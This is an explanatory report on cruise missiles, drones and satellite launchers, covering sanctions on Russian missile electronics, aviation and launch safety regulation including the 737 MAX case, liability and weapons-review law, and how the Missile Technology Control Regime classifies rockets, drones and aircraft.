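The Shahed is cheap enough that its users can afford to lose most of them. In 2025 Russia launched tens of thousands of Shahed-type drones and decoys at Ukraine, far more than the number of cruise missiles it had. But a slow drone is effective only against a defender who is short of radars, guns or rested crews. In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones and 30 cruise missiles at Israel. Israel, the United States and several other countries had hours to shoot them down, and the Israeli military said none of them entered Israeli airspace. The few weapons that got through were ballistic missiles.

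### Western chips in Russian missiles

Russia's regular cruise missiles have purpose-made engines and warheads, but some of their electronics are not purpose-made. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, reported on its examination of 27 Russian weapons and other military systems, most of them recovered in Ukraine. Its researchers found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, 318 of them from American companies. One cruise missile, the 9M727, contained 31 foreign parts.

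About 80 of the 450 kinds of parts were subject to US export controls before the war. The rest were ordinary goods. A memory chip or voltage regulator in a missile's computer may be the same as one in a washing machine or a car, and its maker may have sold it to a distributor who resold it to another distributor. Counts like these show how much Russia relied on Western designs, but they give little evidence of how the parts reached Russia. An investigator who finds an American chip usually can't tell from the chip alone whether Russia bought it in 2014 or last year.

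Russia kept making Kh-101 cruise missiles after the United States and its allies banned most sales of advanced electronics to it in February 2022, although many officials had expected missile production to suffer within months. Conflict Armament Research investigators read the factory markings on pieces of Kh-101s from a November 2022 attack on Kyiv and concluded that Russia had made at least one of the missiles that summer and another in the autumn. Russia had either stored enough parts or was still buying them. RUSI later estimated that Kh-101 production rose from about 50 in 2021 to more than 400 in 2023.

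Chip deliveries to Russia fell sharply in the spring of 2022, then recovered by the end of the year as traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere took over the supply. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics, working with an international group of sanctions experts, calculated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported only about 10% less of the goods it most needed for weapons than it had before the sanctions.

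Governments tightened the rules slowly. During 2023 they agreed a common list of the parts that mattered most, which gave customs officers fewer items to look for. In December 2023, 22 months after the invasion, the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Several Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, and trade in the listed goods dipped for a while. Russia also had to pay more. The Bank of Finland's research institute found that between 2021 and 2024 the price of export-controlled goods from China rose by about 87% for Russian buyers, compared with 9% for buyers in other countries.

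The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, argues that dual-use technology has made the traditional barriers ineffective, and points to Russia's repeated success in getting controlled missile components. The controls did not stop production, but they did make each missile more expensive and force Russia to spend effort on smuggling. Chips are such a small part of a missile's cost, though, that even doubling their price prevents few strikes. Sanctions would probably have done more if governments had agreed on the short list and the threat to banks in the first weeks, before the new traders were established.

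### What is still scarce

Buyers can accept a lower success rate from a low-cost missile. The price of a hit is roughly the price of a missile divided by the share of missiles that arrive. A missile that costs a fifth as much as a Tomahawk is therefore just as good a buy if it gets through a fifth as often and its warhead is equally useful. Vaynman and Volpe quote a US Air Force officer, David Nicholls, who argued in 2000 that cruise missiles were more effective than crewed aircraft as long as losses stayed below 80%. By that standard, three Flamingos out of five is an excellent result, although a single raid is weak evidence.

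Several makers have built cruise missiles with civilian parts. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that the Banderol, a small Russian cruise missile, uses a commercially available Chinese jet engine and motors that a South Korean company makes for robots. The American company Anduril advertises that its Barracuda missiles can be assembled with about ten tools. As Gormley predicted, commercial parts have made it cheaper to start building cruise missiles, and countries with some engineering skill can now make one of this sort in a year or two.

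Warheads limit how cheap a cruise missile can be. Nine basic Shaheds carry about as much explosive as one conventional Tomahawk, but nine small explosions do not break through the concrete that one large explosion can. Fire Point makes almost everything in the Flamingo, but other Ukrainian firms supply the warhead, and Korshak describes the missile as "armed with old bombs". Ukraine inherited old bombs from the Soviet Union. A country without an arms industry would have to make or import its warheads.

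The means of getting through enemy defences are also scarce. Jamming has become so common in Ukraine that a plain civilian satellite receiver is often useless near a target, and both sides fit special antennas to resist it. Planners also need to know the current positions of the enemy's radars, which requires satellites, aircraft or agents. Ukraine gets part of that information from its allies. These difficulties may be why the simplest weapons still carry out most of the strikes. At a Paris arms fair in June 2026, Terekh told Janes that Fire Point's cheaper FP-1 and FP-2 drones made between 5 and 20 strikes a day, while the Flamingo was used only "sometimes" (Rozouvan (2026), in *Eurosatory 2026*).

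Rocket fuel is a less obvious bottleneck. A missile launched from the ground needs a rocket booster, and civil aviation has nothing suitable. Fire Point chose to make its fuel in Denmark, out of reach of most Russian attacks. Thomas (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Flamingo missile maker’s new Danish plant delayed to 2027* that the Danish government removed more than 20 legal barriers for the plant, but the original building failed safety requirements and its replacement will not be ready until late 2027. The estimated cost has roughly tripled, and Denmark has provided a state guarantee of $112.6 million, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Denmark puts a $112.6 million state guarantee behind the maker*.

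Fire Point will soon need much more of that fuel because its next two weapons are ballistic missiles, for which used engines are not available from scrapyards. At the end of October 2026, the company said it would keep making the Flamingo but had no plans for another cruise missile, according to Daily News' *Fire Point не робитиме нових крилатих ракет, бо "Фламінго" достатньо* (2026).

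## Who decides that each machine is safe enough to fly?

Fire Point could put worn-out engines in the Flamingo because no aviation authority has to approve a cruise missile. The legal meaning of "safe" differs for each machine because the rules protect different people. Regulators check that an airliner is safe for the people on board and that a launch vehicle is safe for the people underneath it. Armed forces check that a cruise missile is safe for their own side and lawful to use.

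### How regulators approve an airliner

A company that wants to sell a new airliner needs type certification, a regulator's approval of the design as safe for civil flight. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company and the FAA first agree which rules apply, normally those in force on the date of the application. If the design has a feature that the rules did not anticipate, the FAA writes special conditions for it. (In 2026 the FAA proposed new airliner rules that would reduce the need for such conditions and for exemptions, according to the US Department of Transportation.)

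The company then proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule, and spends several years on the calculations and tests. Engineers load a wing to one and a half times the greatest force they expect in service. Volunteers have to get out of a full cabin within 90 seconds, using half the exits. Test pilots fly the aircraft at the limits of its permitted speeds and weights. If the results satisfy the FAA, it issues the type certificate.

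That certificate covers only the design. The company also needs approval for its factory, and each aircraft needs its own certificate showing that it matches the approved design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. The design called for four bolts to hold the panel in place, but the aircraft left the factory without them.

Regulators continue to oversee a design for as long as airlines fly it. Manufacturers have to report dangerous defects, and the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change every aircraft or engine of a type. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG Engines* (2026), for example, proposed one in June for engines made in Germany. When an airliner crashes, a separate body investigates so the regulator does not judge its own decisions. Under international rules,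 investigators aim to prevent further accidents and not to assign blame, which makes it easier for crews and engineers to admit mistakes.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Engineers rate each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and the worse the harm, the rarer the failure has to be. The table gives the limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on this part of the rules.

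| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

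The figure of one in a billion comes from the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s. Airliners then had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and the regulator estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore set a limit of one such accident per 10 million hours for all systems combined. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so it assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 failures that could be catastrophic and allowed each a hundredth of that limit. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it.

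Suppose airlines fly 5,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours each a year over 25 years, a total of 375 million flight hours. A failure exactly at the limit would be expected to happen about 0.4 times in the life of the whole fleet. This fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable", which is a failure not expected to happen on any aircraft of the type. But 100 different failures at the limit would cause about 37 accidents, so the limit is tolerable only if most failures are much rarer than it allows.

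No one can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of individual parts. The calculation is easy to get wrong if two parts that seem independent can fail for the same reason. The FAA therefore also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. This rule is the main reason airliners have spare systems.

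### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. The MAX had made fewer than a million flights by then, so its accident rate was hundreds of times the target for a catastrophic failure.

The MAX's engines were bigger and mounted further forward than those on older 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

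The ban on catastrophic single failures should have ruled out this design, but Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major", a category the ban does not cover. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and switch off the motor that moved the tail. But in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In the accidents, the false readings also set off several other warnings, and Boeing had not tested how crews would cope with all of them together.

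The FAA also missed chances to find the mistake. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far as in the first version, but some FAA officials never learned of the change. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training.

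After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind crews how to stop a runaway tail motor. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and many others had done so, and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The new version of MCAS compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time they show too steep an angle.

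In 2020 Congress told the FAA to require clearer records of possible failures and of how quickly pilots would respond. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA therefore asks companies to check with pilots and other specialists that a crew would notice a warning and act in time. But the FAA still considers it impossible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, a company may assume that the crew will respond correctly. A safety case that includes a very precise number can still depend on a judgement about how the crew will behave, as Boeing's did.

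### What a launch licence covers

A rocket could not come close to meeting an airliner's safety standard. Even reliable launchers fail perhaps once in a hundred flights, and new ones fail much more often. The FAA therefore licenses launches instead of certifying rocket designs as safe, and its main requirement is that the operator keep a failure from hurting the public.

The limits are in the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, part of the US rules for commercial launches. The main one is a limit of 0.0001 expected casualties among the public for each launch, from lift-off to orbit. A casualty is a death or a serious injury. For each stretch of the flight, an analyst multiplies the chance that the rocket fails there by the number of people its debris would probably hit:

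expected casualties = chance of failure × area that the debris makes dangerous × people per square kilometre

The analyst then adds up all the stretches. The figures below are for an imaginary coastal launch whose path crosses one thinly populated island.

| Where the debris would fall | Chance of failure | Dangerous area | People per km² | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea near the launch site | 3% | 0.01 km² | 0.05 | 0.000015 |
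| Island | 0.5% | 0.002 km² | 4 | 0.00004 |
| Open ocean | 2% | 0.002 km² | 0.01 | 0.0000004 |
| Total | 5.5% | | | 0.000055 |

The launch meets the limit, although the rocket has more than a one in twenty chance of failing. If the island had ten people per square kilometre instead of four, the total would be about 0.000115 and the operator would have to choose another route or show that the rocket was more reliable. The limit protects bystanders strictly. Even 200 launches a year, all exactly at the limit, would cause an average of one casualty every 50 years.

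A low average risk can still include a rare disaster, so operators also have to consider what would happen if the rocket failed. In the example, a failure above the island would cause an average of 0.008 casualties. This exceeds the threshold of 0.001, so the operator needs either a system that can end the flight, usually by destroying the rocket or shutting down its engines, or very good evidence that the rocket is reliable. In addition, no individual member of the public may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty, and operators have to close enough airspace to keep the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft within the same limit.

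In January 2025 a SpaceX Starship broke up during a test flight and scattered debris near the Turks and Caicos Islands in the Caribbean. Airliners had to turn back or wait, but nobody was reported hurt. The rules for protecting the public largely worked even though the rocket was lost, whereas the loss of an airliner is itself a failure of the safety system.

### Changes to the launch rules in 2025 and 2026

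The current rules, known as Part 450, took effect in March 2021, and operators with older licences had until 9 March 2026 to switch to them, according to the FAA. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the transport secretary to reconsider Part 450 to speed up licensing. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*, reported a first set of proposals in July 2026. Five more followed in October, including one to combine three safety analyses into a single submission, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*.

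In November the FAA proposed another three changes, open for comment until 9 December (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). One would let operators show that an object falling uncontrolled from orbit would break into pieces too small and too scattered to injure several people at once, instead of calculating the expected casualties from a failure. Another would let operators switch off the flight termination system during one phase and switch it on again later. The last would clarify a calculation that some applicants had misread.

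None of the November proposals would change the limit of 0.0001, but it could still change later. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *SpARC450 Recommendation Report* recommends reviewing the risk criteria, and the US Department of Transportation plans a larger overhaul in 2027.

### Passengers on rockets

Since 2004, Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people on board commercial spacecraft, to give a new industry time to learn. It has extended the ban several times. The current ban ends on 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

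Until then, passengers fly at their own risk. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* page explains that operators must tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. Operators must also describe the known hazards and give the vehicle's safety record. The FAA sets some rules for crews, because a pilot who loses control could endanger people on the ground. It also requires a successful test flight before a vehicle carries paying passengers, and it can restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to doing so.

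Roughly one crewed spaceflight in a hundred has ended in deaths, while airline passengers face odds of dying of one in several million. No tourist has died on a commercial spaceflight, although a test flight in 2014 killed a pilot. In 2023 the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready to start moving to safety rules. An industry committee disagreed in April 2025, finding no urgent need for rules because the industry was still at an early stage and had a lot to learn. Critics answer that companies have made slow progress on voluntary standards in two decades, which suggests that they won't hurry without a deadline.

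### Who pays for damage from space

Governments have accepted much stricter liability for rockets than airlines owe their passengers. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state must pay for any damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. For a collision in space, the victim has to prove fault. A launching state is any state that launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or the launch site. Several states can therefore be liable for one private rocket, and the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

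In January 1978 Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, came down over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million. The Liability Convention does not cover a launching state's own citizens, who must rely on national law. In the United States, launch companies must show that they can pay claims up to a maximum the FAA sets, usually with insurance. The government covers claims above that, up to a much higher ceiling. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that Congress was extending this arrangement to September 2028.

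Governments owe compensation for damage caused by private launches, which gives them a financial reason to supervise those launches. The amount depends on the damage, not on whether the rocket could also serve as a missile.

### What "safe" means for a cruise missile

Cruise missile testers protect bystanders in much the same way as launch companies. They close an area of sea or desert, fit the missile with a device that can end its flight, and calculate the expected casualties. The standard shared by American military test ranges has the same general limit for the public as the FAA's launch rules, 0.0001 expected casualties per mission. Designers also have to protect the crews who store and carry the weapon. US standards allow no more than a one in a million chance that a fuze arms or fires before anyone has deliberately started the arming process.

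A separate legal review deals with the people the missile might be used against. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The reviewers, usually government lawyers, consider whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. The German V-1 of 1944, an early cruise missile, would probably have failed because it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. A modern cruise missile that lands within a few metres of its target easily passes.

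The weapons review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is a weaker check than type certification. The government that wants the weapon conducts the review and does not have to publish the result. Only a minority of the protocol's members are known to have a regular review procedure. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Unlike the rules for airliners and launchers, Article 36 does cover conversion. A member state that turned a satellite launcher into a missile would be acquiring a new weapon and would have to review it. That review would cover whether the missile could be used lawfully, but not whether the state should have it.

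Once a war begins, commanders must apply the law of armed conflict to each attack. They may attack only military targets and must take precautions to spare civilians. They must cancel an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. But they may kill enemy soldiers, and an attack that also kills civilians can be lawful if the harm is not excessive. A cruise missile can therefore pass the test range's checks, the legal review and the commander's assessment and still lawfully kill the people it hits.

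### Civil and state aircraft

Article 3 of the 1944 Chicago Convention separates civil from state aircraft by use. Aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" count as state aircraft and need special permission to fly over or land in another country.

The 1944 definition is based on use, unlike the performance limits on German aircraft of the 1920s. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), by the staff of the UN aviation agency, adds that the experts who wrote those limits had first told the Allies that the task was impossible. Between 1919 and 1922, three committees of experts separately concluded that nothing could prevent civil aviation from being converted to military use without also harming it. The 1944 definition avoids this problem, though its drafters left no official record of why they chose their wording.

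It also means that one design can fall into both classes. The US Navy's C-40 is a Boeing 737 with an FAA-approved design, but it is a state aircraft because the navy flies it. Classification is harder when an army charters an airliner to carry soldiers, because the aircraft may look civil in every way, with an airline's crew and markings. According to ICAO, registration, markings and ownership matter only as evidence of the aircraft's use. SKYbrary's *State Aircraft* (2022) gives a simpler rule used by European air traffic managers, who count any aircraft on a military register as a state aircraft, along with any civil-registered aircraft in military service.

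### Weapons against civil aircraft

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The following year governments adopted Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and to avoid endangering the people on board when intercepting an aircraft. The article came into force in 1998.

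The strongest test of the article so far is Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a surface-to-air missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. On 12 May 2025, ICAO's council voted that Russia had failed to meet its obligations, the first time it had decided the merits of a dispute between states. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia argues that the convention does not apply during armed conflict. Even if the court accepted that argument, the law of armed conflict would forbid a deliberate attack on an airliner full of civilians.

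Hijacked airliners are a harder case, because an aircraft that terrorists are using as a weapon is still not in military service. Article 3 bis leaves states' rights under the UN Charter unchanged, including the right of self-defence, but lawyers disagree about whether this allows a government to shoot down an airliner carrying its own citizens. A 2005 German law let the defence minister order such an attack, but the Constitutional Court struck it down a year later because it allowed the state to kill innocent people on board.

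### Why a safe design can still be converted

Type certification deals almost entirely with accidents. Engineers have to consider gusts, lightning, bird strikes and cabin fires, but the FAA's definition of such outside events excludes sabotage and similar deliberate acts. Separate design rules cover some security threats, for instance by requiring large new airliners to have strong cockpit doors and a place where the crew can put a suspected bomb to limit the damage. These rules protect an aircraft from someone on board but don't stop its owner from converting it.

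Article 4 of the Chicago Convention commits member states not to use civil aviation for purposes that conflict with the convention's aims. It doesn't limit aircraft design or provide inspectors to look for hidden bomb racks. A government that converts an airliner for military use can also move it to a military register, and its own armed forces then decide whether it is safe to fly.

A launch licence involves more security checks. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists a payload review alongside the safety and environmental reviews, and officials can object if a launch would harm national security or foreign policy. These checks could stop a company from launching a weapon, but officials judge one mission and its cargo. The imaginary 310-tonne launcher could meet every casualty limit by launching from an empty coast and still be able to carry nearly 14 tonnes to another continent.

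## How does the international missile regime sort complete aircraft and rockets?

A launch licence covers a single flight, so a company that wants to sell the rocket to another country also needs an export licence. Most of the countries that build large rockets coordinate their export licences through the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its members sort complete machines by how heavy a load they could carry and how far, regardless of purpose, so a satellite launcher is in the same class as ballistic missiles. They leave out any aircraft with a crew, which is why an airliner isn't on the list even though it can carry far more than most missiles.

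### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States helped India, Brazil, Pakistan and other countries develop research and space rockets. Tom Karako, a missile analyst who wants looser controls, describes in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* how this policy changed. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya tested missiles between 1978 and 1980, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India launched its own satellite in 1980. Much of the necessary technology was for sale. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, quotes a US government report for 1980 warning that a buyer could collect American missile technology "component by component" under ordinary commercial licences. In November 1982 President Reagan ordered officials to restrict nuclear-capable missiles and civilian rocket technology.

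The thresholds go back to a Pentagon working group that met on 3 June 1983. Speier (1995), who helped design and negotiate the regime, describes their origin in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. The group wanted to control missiles that could deliver 500 kg over 300 km and land within 10 km of the target at least half the time. The weight came from a staff member at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, who estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The distance was based on Korea, the smallest area where officials expected such missiles to appear. A commander there would want to keep missiles well behind the front line and still reach targets well beyond it. (Bowen says the distance referred mainly to the Middle East, but Speier's account is first-hand.) The group chose the accuracy threshold because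 a 20-kiloton bomb would do much less damage to a spread-out city if it typically missed by more than 10 km.

The accuracy figure no longer applies to complete missiles but still applies to guidance systems, which fall into the top class if their error is no more than 3.33% of the range, or 10 km at a range of 300 km.

All three figures are based on a crude nuclear weapon and its likely target. They are a poor guide to modern missiles that can hit a chosen building with 200 kg of conventional explosive, because such missiles were not a concern in 1983.

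The other six governments in the talks took about 18 months to accept that controls on missiles would not work without controls on satellite launchers. Controlling launchers meant restricting civilian goods as well as weapons, which could spoil joint space projects and annoy developing countries. On 16 April 1987 the United States, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom announced the regime. The White House's *Statement by the Assistant to the President for Press Relations* (1987) also gave a commercial reason for acting together: a common list would stop any of the seven from gaining an advantage over the others.

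### What members agree to do

The MTCR is a voluntary arrangement with no treaty, inspectors or court. According to the regime's handbook, MTCR (2017), members do not decide on licences as a group, and they change the rules only by consensus. Each government applies the common rules to its own exporters. Members also agree not to approve a sale that another member has refused, a policy called "no undercut".

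In November 1990, Congress made the arrangement less voluntary by requiring the US government to punish companies, American or foreign, that took part in trade the regime was meant to prevent. The law made some exceptions for sales that another member had authorised. President Bush's administration had opposed it because it wanted to be free to weigh concerns about missile trade against its other interests.

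Category I, the first of the list's two parts, contains complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can deliver at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, and major subsystems such as rocket stages, large rocket engines and re-entry vehicles. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" these exports. They may approve one on "rare occasions" if the buyer's government gives binding assurances and the seller's government takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. "Until further notice", members will not authorise any exports of production facilities for Category I items, since a country that gets a missile factory can become a supplier itself.

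Category II contains the smaller rockets and drones that can still fly 300 km, and a long list of parts, materials and equipment with other uses. Governments decide on these case by case.

The original guidelines, in the U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), dealt only with nuclear weapons. The U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993) added chemical and biological weapons. Because these may weigh far less than 500 kg, members agreed to apply the strong presumption of denial to a missile of any size if they believe the buyer intends it for such weapons. The 1993 text also says that governments should show particular restraint over Category I exports "regardless of their purpose". This phrase, which is not in the 1987 version, matters most for satellite launchers.

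Sellers have an incentive to understate what a missile can do, so the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range and payload by capability. Range is the farthest the vehicle can travel one way with full fuel. For a drone, officials assume the most economical speed and height, and they ignore limits such as the reach of its radio link. Payload is everything on board that does not help to keep the vehicle flying, including cameras, bomb racks and removable parachutes. Officials must also consider how much range the buyer could trade for payload, or the reverse.

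China said its M-11 missile had a range of 280 km, just under the 300 km limit. The United States argued that with a lighter warhead the M-11 could exceed that limit and still carry over 500 kg. China rejected this argument for years, and sold M-11 technology to Pakistan in the meantime. In October 1994 it agreed that missiles should be judged by their "inherent capability".

### Sorting the machines

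Airliners fall outside the regime because its guidelines cover delivery systems "other than manned aircraft". The 787-10 is therefore excluded, even though it can carry 33.6 tonnes for about 11,200 km, which is 67 times the payload threshold and 37 times the range threshold. Members may also export listed jet engines as part of a crewed aircraft or as spare parts for one.

An aircraft loses the exemption if someone converts it to fly without a crew. An airliner that can fly itself to a target is an uncrewed aircraft with a very large payload, and the Annex covers the software for such a conversion. In 1922, the Allies similarly banned German civil aircraft that could fly without a pilot.

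A launcher falls under "complete rocket systems", which the Annex says include satellite launchers. The imaginary 310-tonne rocket from earlier is far above the threshold. Much smaller launchers usually are too, even if they can put only 100 kg into orbit, because a flight of 300 km takes far less speed. (A crew makes no difference here, because the exemption is only for aircraft.)

The Tomahawk is a less obvious case because its warheads, 450 kg in the conventional version and 123 kg in the nuclear one, are too light for Category I. But the trade-off rule counts the payload each version could carry over 300 km. By the range equation, the nuclear Tomahawk would burn about 59 kg of its 513 kg of fuel on a flight of that length at sea level. Replacing the other 454 kg with warhead would give it a payload of about 577 kg. The same calculation gives the conventional version more than 650 kg.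 Officials would probably put both versions in Category I, whether or not the airframe has room for such a warhead.

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large American military drone, can carry about 1.7 tonnes and fly well over 1,000 km, so it is in Category I as well. Unlike a cruise missile, it returns and lands, but this does not change its category under the Annex.

| Machine | What it could carry | Class under the MTCR | Export request |
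|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787-10 | 33.6 tonnes over 11,200 km | Outside, because it has a crew | No MTCR limit |
| F-16 fighter | Several tonnes of weapons over hundreds of kilometres | Outside, because it has a crew | No MTCR limit |
| 310-tonne launcher | Nearly 14 tonnes over 10,000 km | Category I | Strong presumption to deny |
| Tomahawk, nuclear | 123 kg over 3,400 km, or about 577 kg over 300 km | Category I after the trade-off | Strong presumption to deny |
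| MQ-9 Reaper | About 1.7 tonnes, range well over 1,000 km | Category I | Strong presumption to deny |
| Shahed-136, basic form | About 50 kg over more than 1,000 km | Category II | Case by case |

Some of the classifications in the table are odd. The F-16 is outside the regime, although NATO countries have assigned F-16s to carry nuclear bombs. The Shahed is in the milder category because the whole drone weighs only about 200 kg.

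### Why the negotiators left out crewed aircraft

Bowen reports that an American official gave two reasons for exempting crewed aircraft at the press conference in April 1987. The first was that missiles could achieve "speed and surprise" far beyond those of crewed aircraft. The second was that there was no feasible way to control the world aircraft market as effectively, since it had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

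The argument about speed works for ballistic missiles, which can reach their targets in minutes, but not for the Tomahawk, which is slower than an airliner. Gormley and McMahon point out that designers adapted the first winged missiles from drones or crewed aircraft, and that cruise missiles are hard to stop mostly because they are small and fly low. If speed had been the test, the regime would have exempted subsonic cruise missiles and covered some fighters.

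The argument about the market is more convincing. In 1987 only a few countries could supply the parts of a long-range rocket, so an agreement among seven of them could make a difference. A similar limit on aircraft would have interfered with airlines and air forces almost everywhere, including the negotiators' own customers. The Allies' experts on German aviation reached much the same view after the First World War.

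China called the exemption unfair. It exported missiles, while the United States and its allies exported most of the aircraft. In November 1995 a Chinese vice foreign minister said that a fighter can carry nuclear, chemical and biological weapons just as a missile can, and that limiting one without the other was "clearly a double standard". He was right about the payloads, but China had its own sales to protect. Controlling missiles still had a purpose, because a defender can see an air base and has a better chance of shooting down a fighter than a ballistic missile.

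### Russia's rocket engines and India

India's rockets needed a better upper stage to put heavy communications satellites into high orbits. Its space agency, ISRO, looked for a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. These propellants give more push per kilogram than any others in common use, but both must stay extremely cold.

According to Frontline, an Indian magazine, Japan refused to share its engine, and talks with the United States for an American one failed. France offered an engine at a price that India's finance ministry rejected. In 1991 (late 1990, according to Bowen), the Soviet space company Glavkosmos agreed to supply two engines and, more importantly, the technology to make them. The Soviet Union was not a member of the MTCR but had promised in June 1990 to follow its guidelines, and Russia took over both that promise and the contract.

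On 11 May 1992 the US government imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and ISRO. The State Department said in a statement, preserved by the Federation of American Scientists, that all the regime's members considered the deal inconsistent with the guidelines. It offered to consider lifting the sanctions if Russia and India gave up the contract. India replied that it only wanted to launch commercial satellites. "Who are the Americans to say they will have missiles and nobody else will?" asked S. K. Singh, a former Indian foreign secretary, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire*.

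Under the list, the engine clearly belonged in Category I. The list includes liquid-fuel rocket engines that can deliver a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Russian engine produced 76 kilonewtons, so it would pass that limit in less than 15 seconds, and an upper stage burns for many minutes. The engine also has to be "usable in" a Category I system, meaning suitable for one, even if it was not designed for that use. Satellite launchers are Category I systems, so an engine that suits a launcher can count as missile technology whether or not anyone would want it in a missile.

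India's defenders thought this last question was the one that mattered. The Wire argues that armed forces need weapons at very short notice, while preparing and fuelling a cryogenic stage takes days. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) adds that no country has put a missile with a cryogenic engine into service. That is true of hydrogen engines, but early missiles such as the R-7 and Atlas used liquid oxygen. India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel.

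The United States had reason to distrust the civilian label because India had used a motor from its SLV-3 satellite launcher in the Agni missile only two years before the deal. But that motor used solid fuel, which suits a missile well. Although India had the better argument about this particular engine, the United States interpreted the rules more accurately.

Russia changed its deal with India more for financial reasons than for engineering ones. It wanted to launch Western satellites and join the international space station, and the United States made both depend on changing the deal. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993), Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian space team, told a parliamentary hearing that the Indian contract was worth $350 million, while good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million. Koptev added that cancelling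 would remove a possible competitor in the launch business. Many Indians suspected that the Americans wanted this too.

Russia suspended the contract in 1993 and negotiated a new one. According to FlightGlobal, it would now deliver seven flight engines and two mock-ups, but not the technology. This restriction made sense if the worry was know-how, since seven engines allow only seven launches, while a country that can make them needs no supplier. However, Bowen cites a report that Russia went on transferring technology in 1993 and completed 60 to 80% of the planned transfers. India first flew a Russian engine in 2001, successfully flew one of its own in 2014, and joined the MTCR in 2016.

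### Launchers in member countries

The engine dispute was between members and outsiders, but members also disagreed about whether they could help each other with launchers. The guidelines say they are "not designed to impede national space programs" as long as those programmes could not contribute to weapons of mass destruction. But the MTCR itself describes the technology in a launcher as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile, so almost any space programme could contribute. The promise therefore means little without some judgement about the country concerned.

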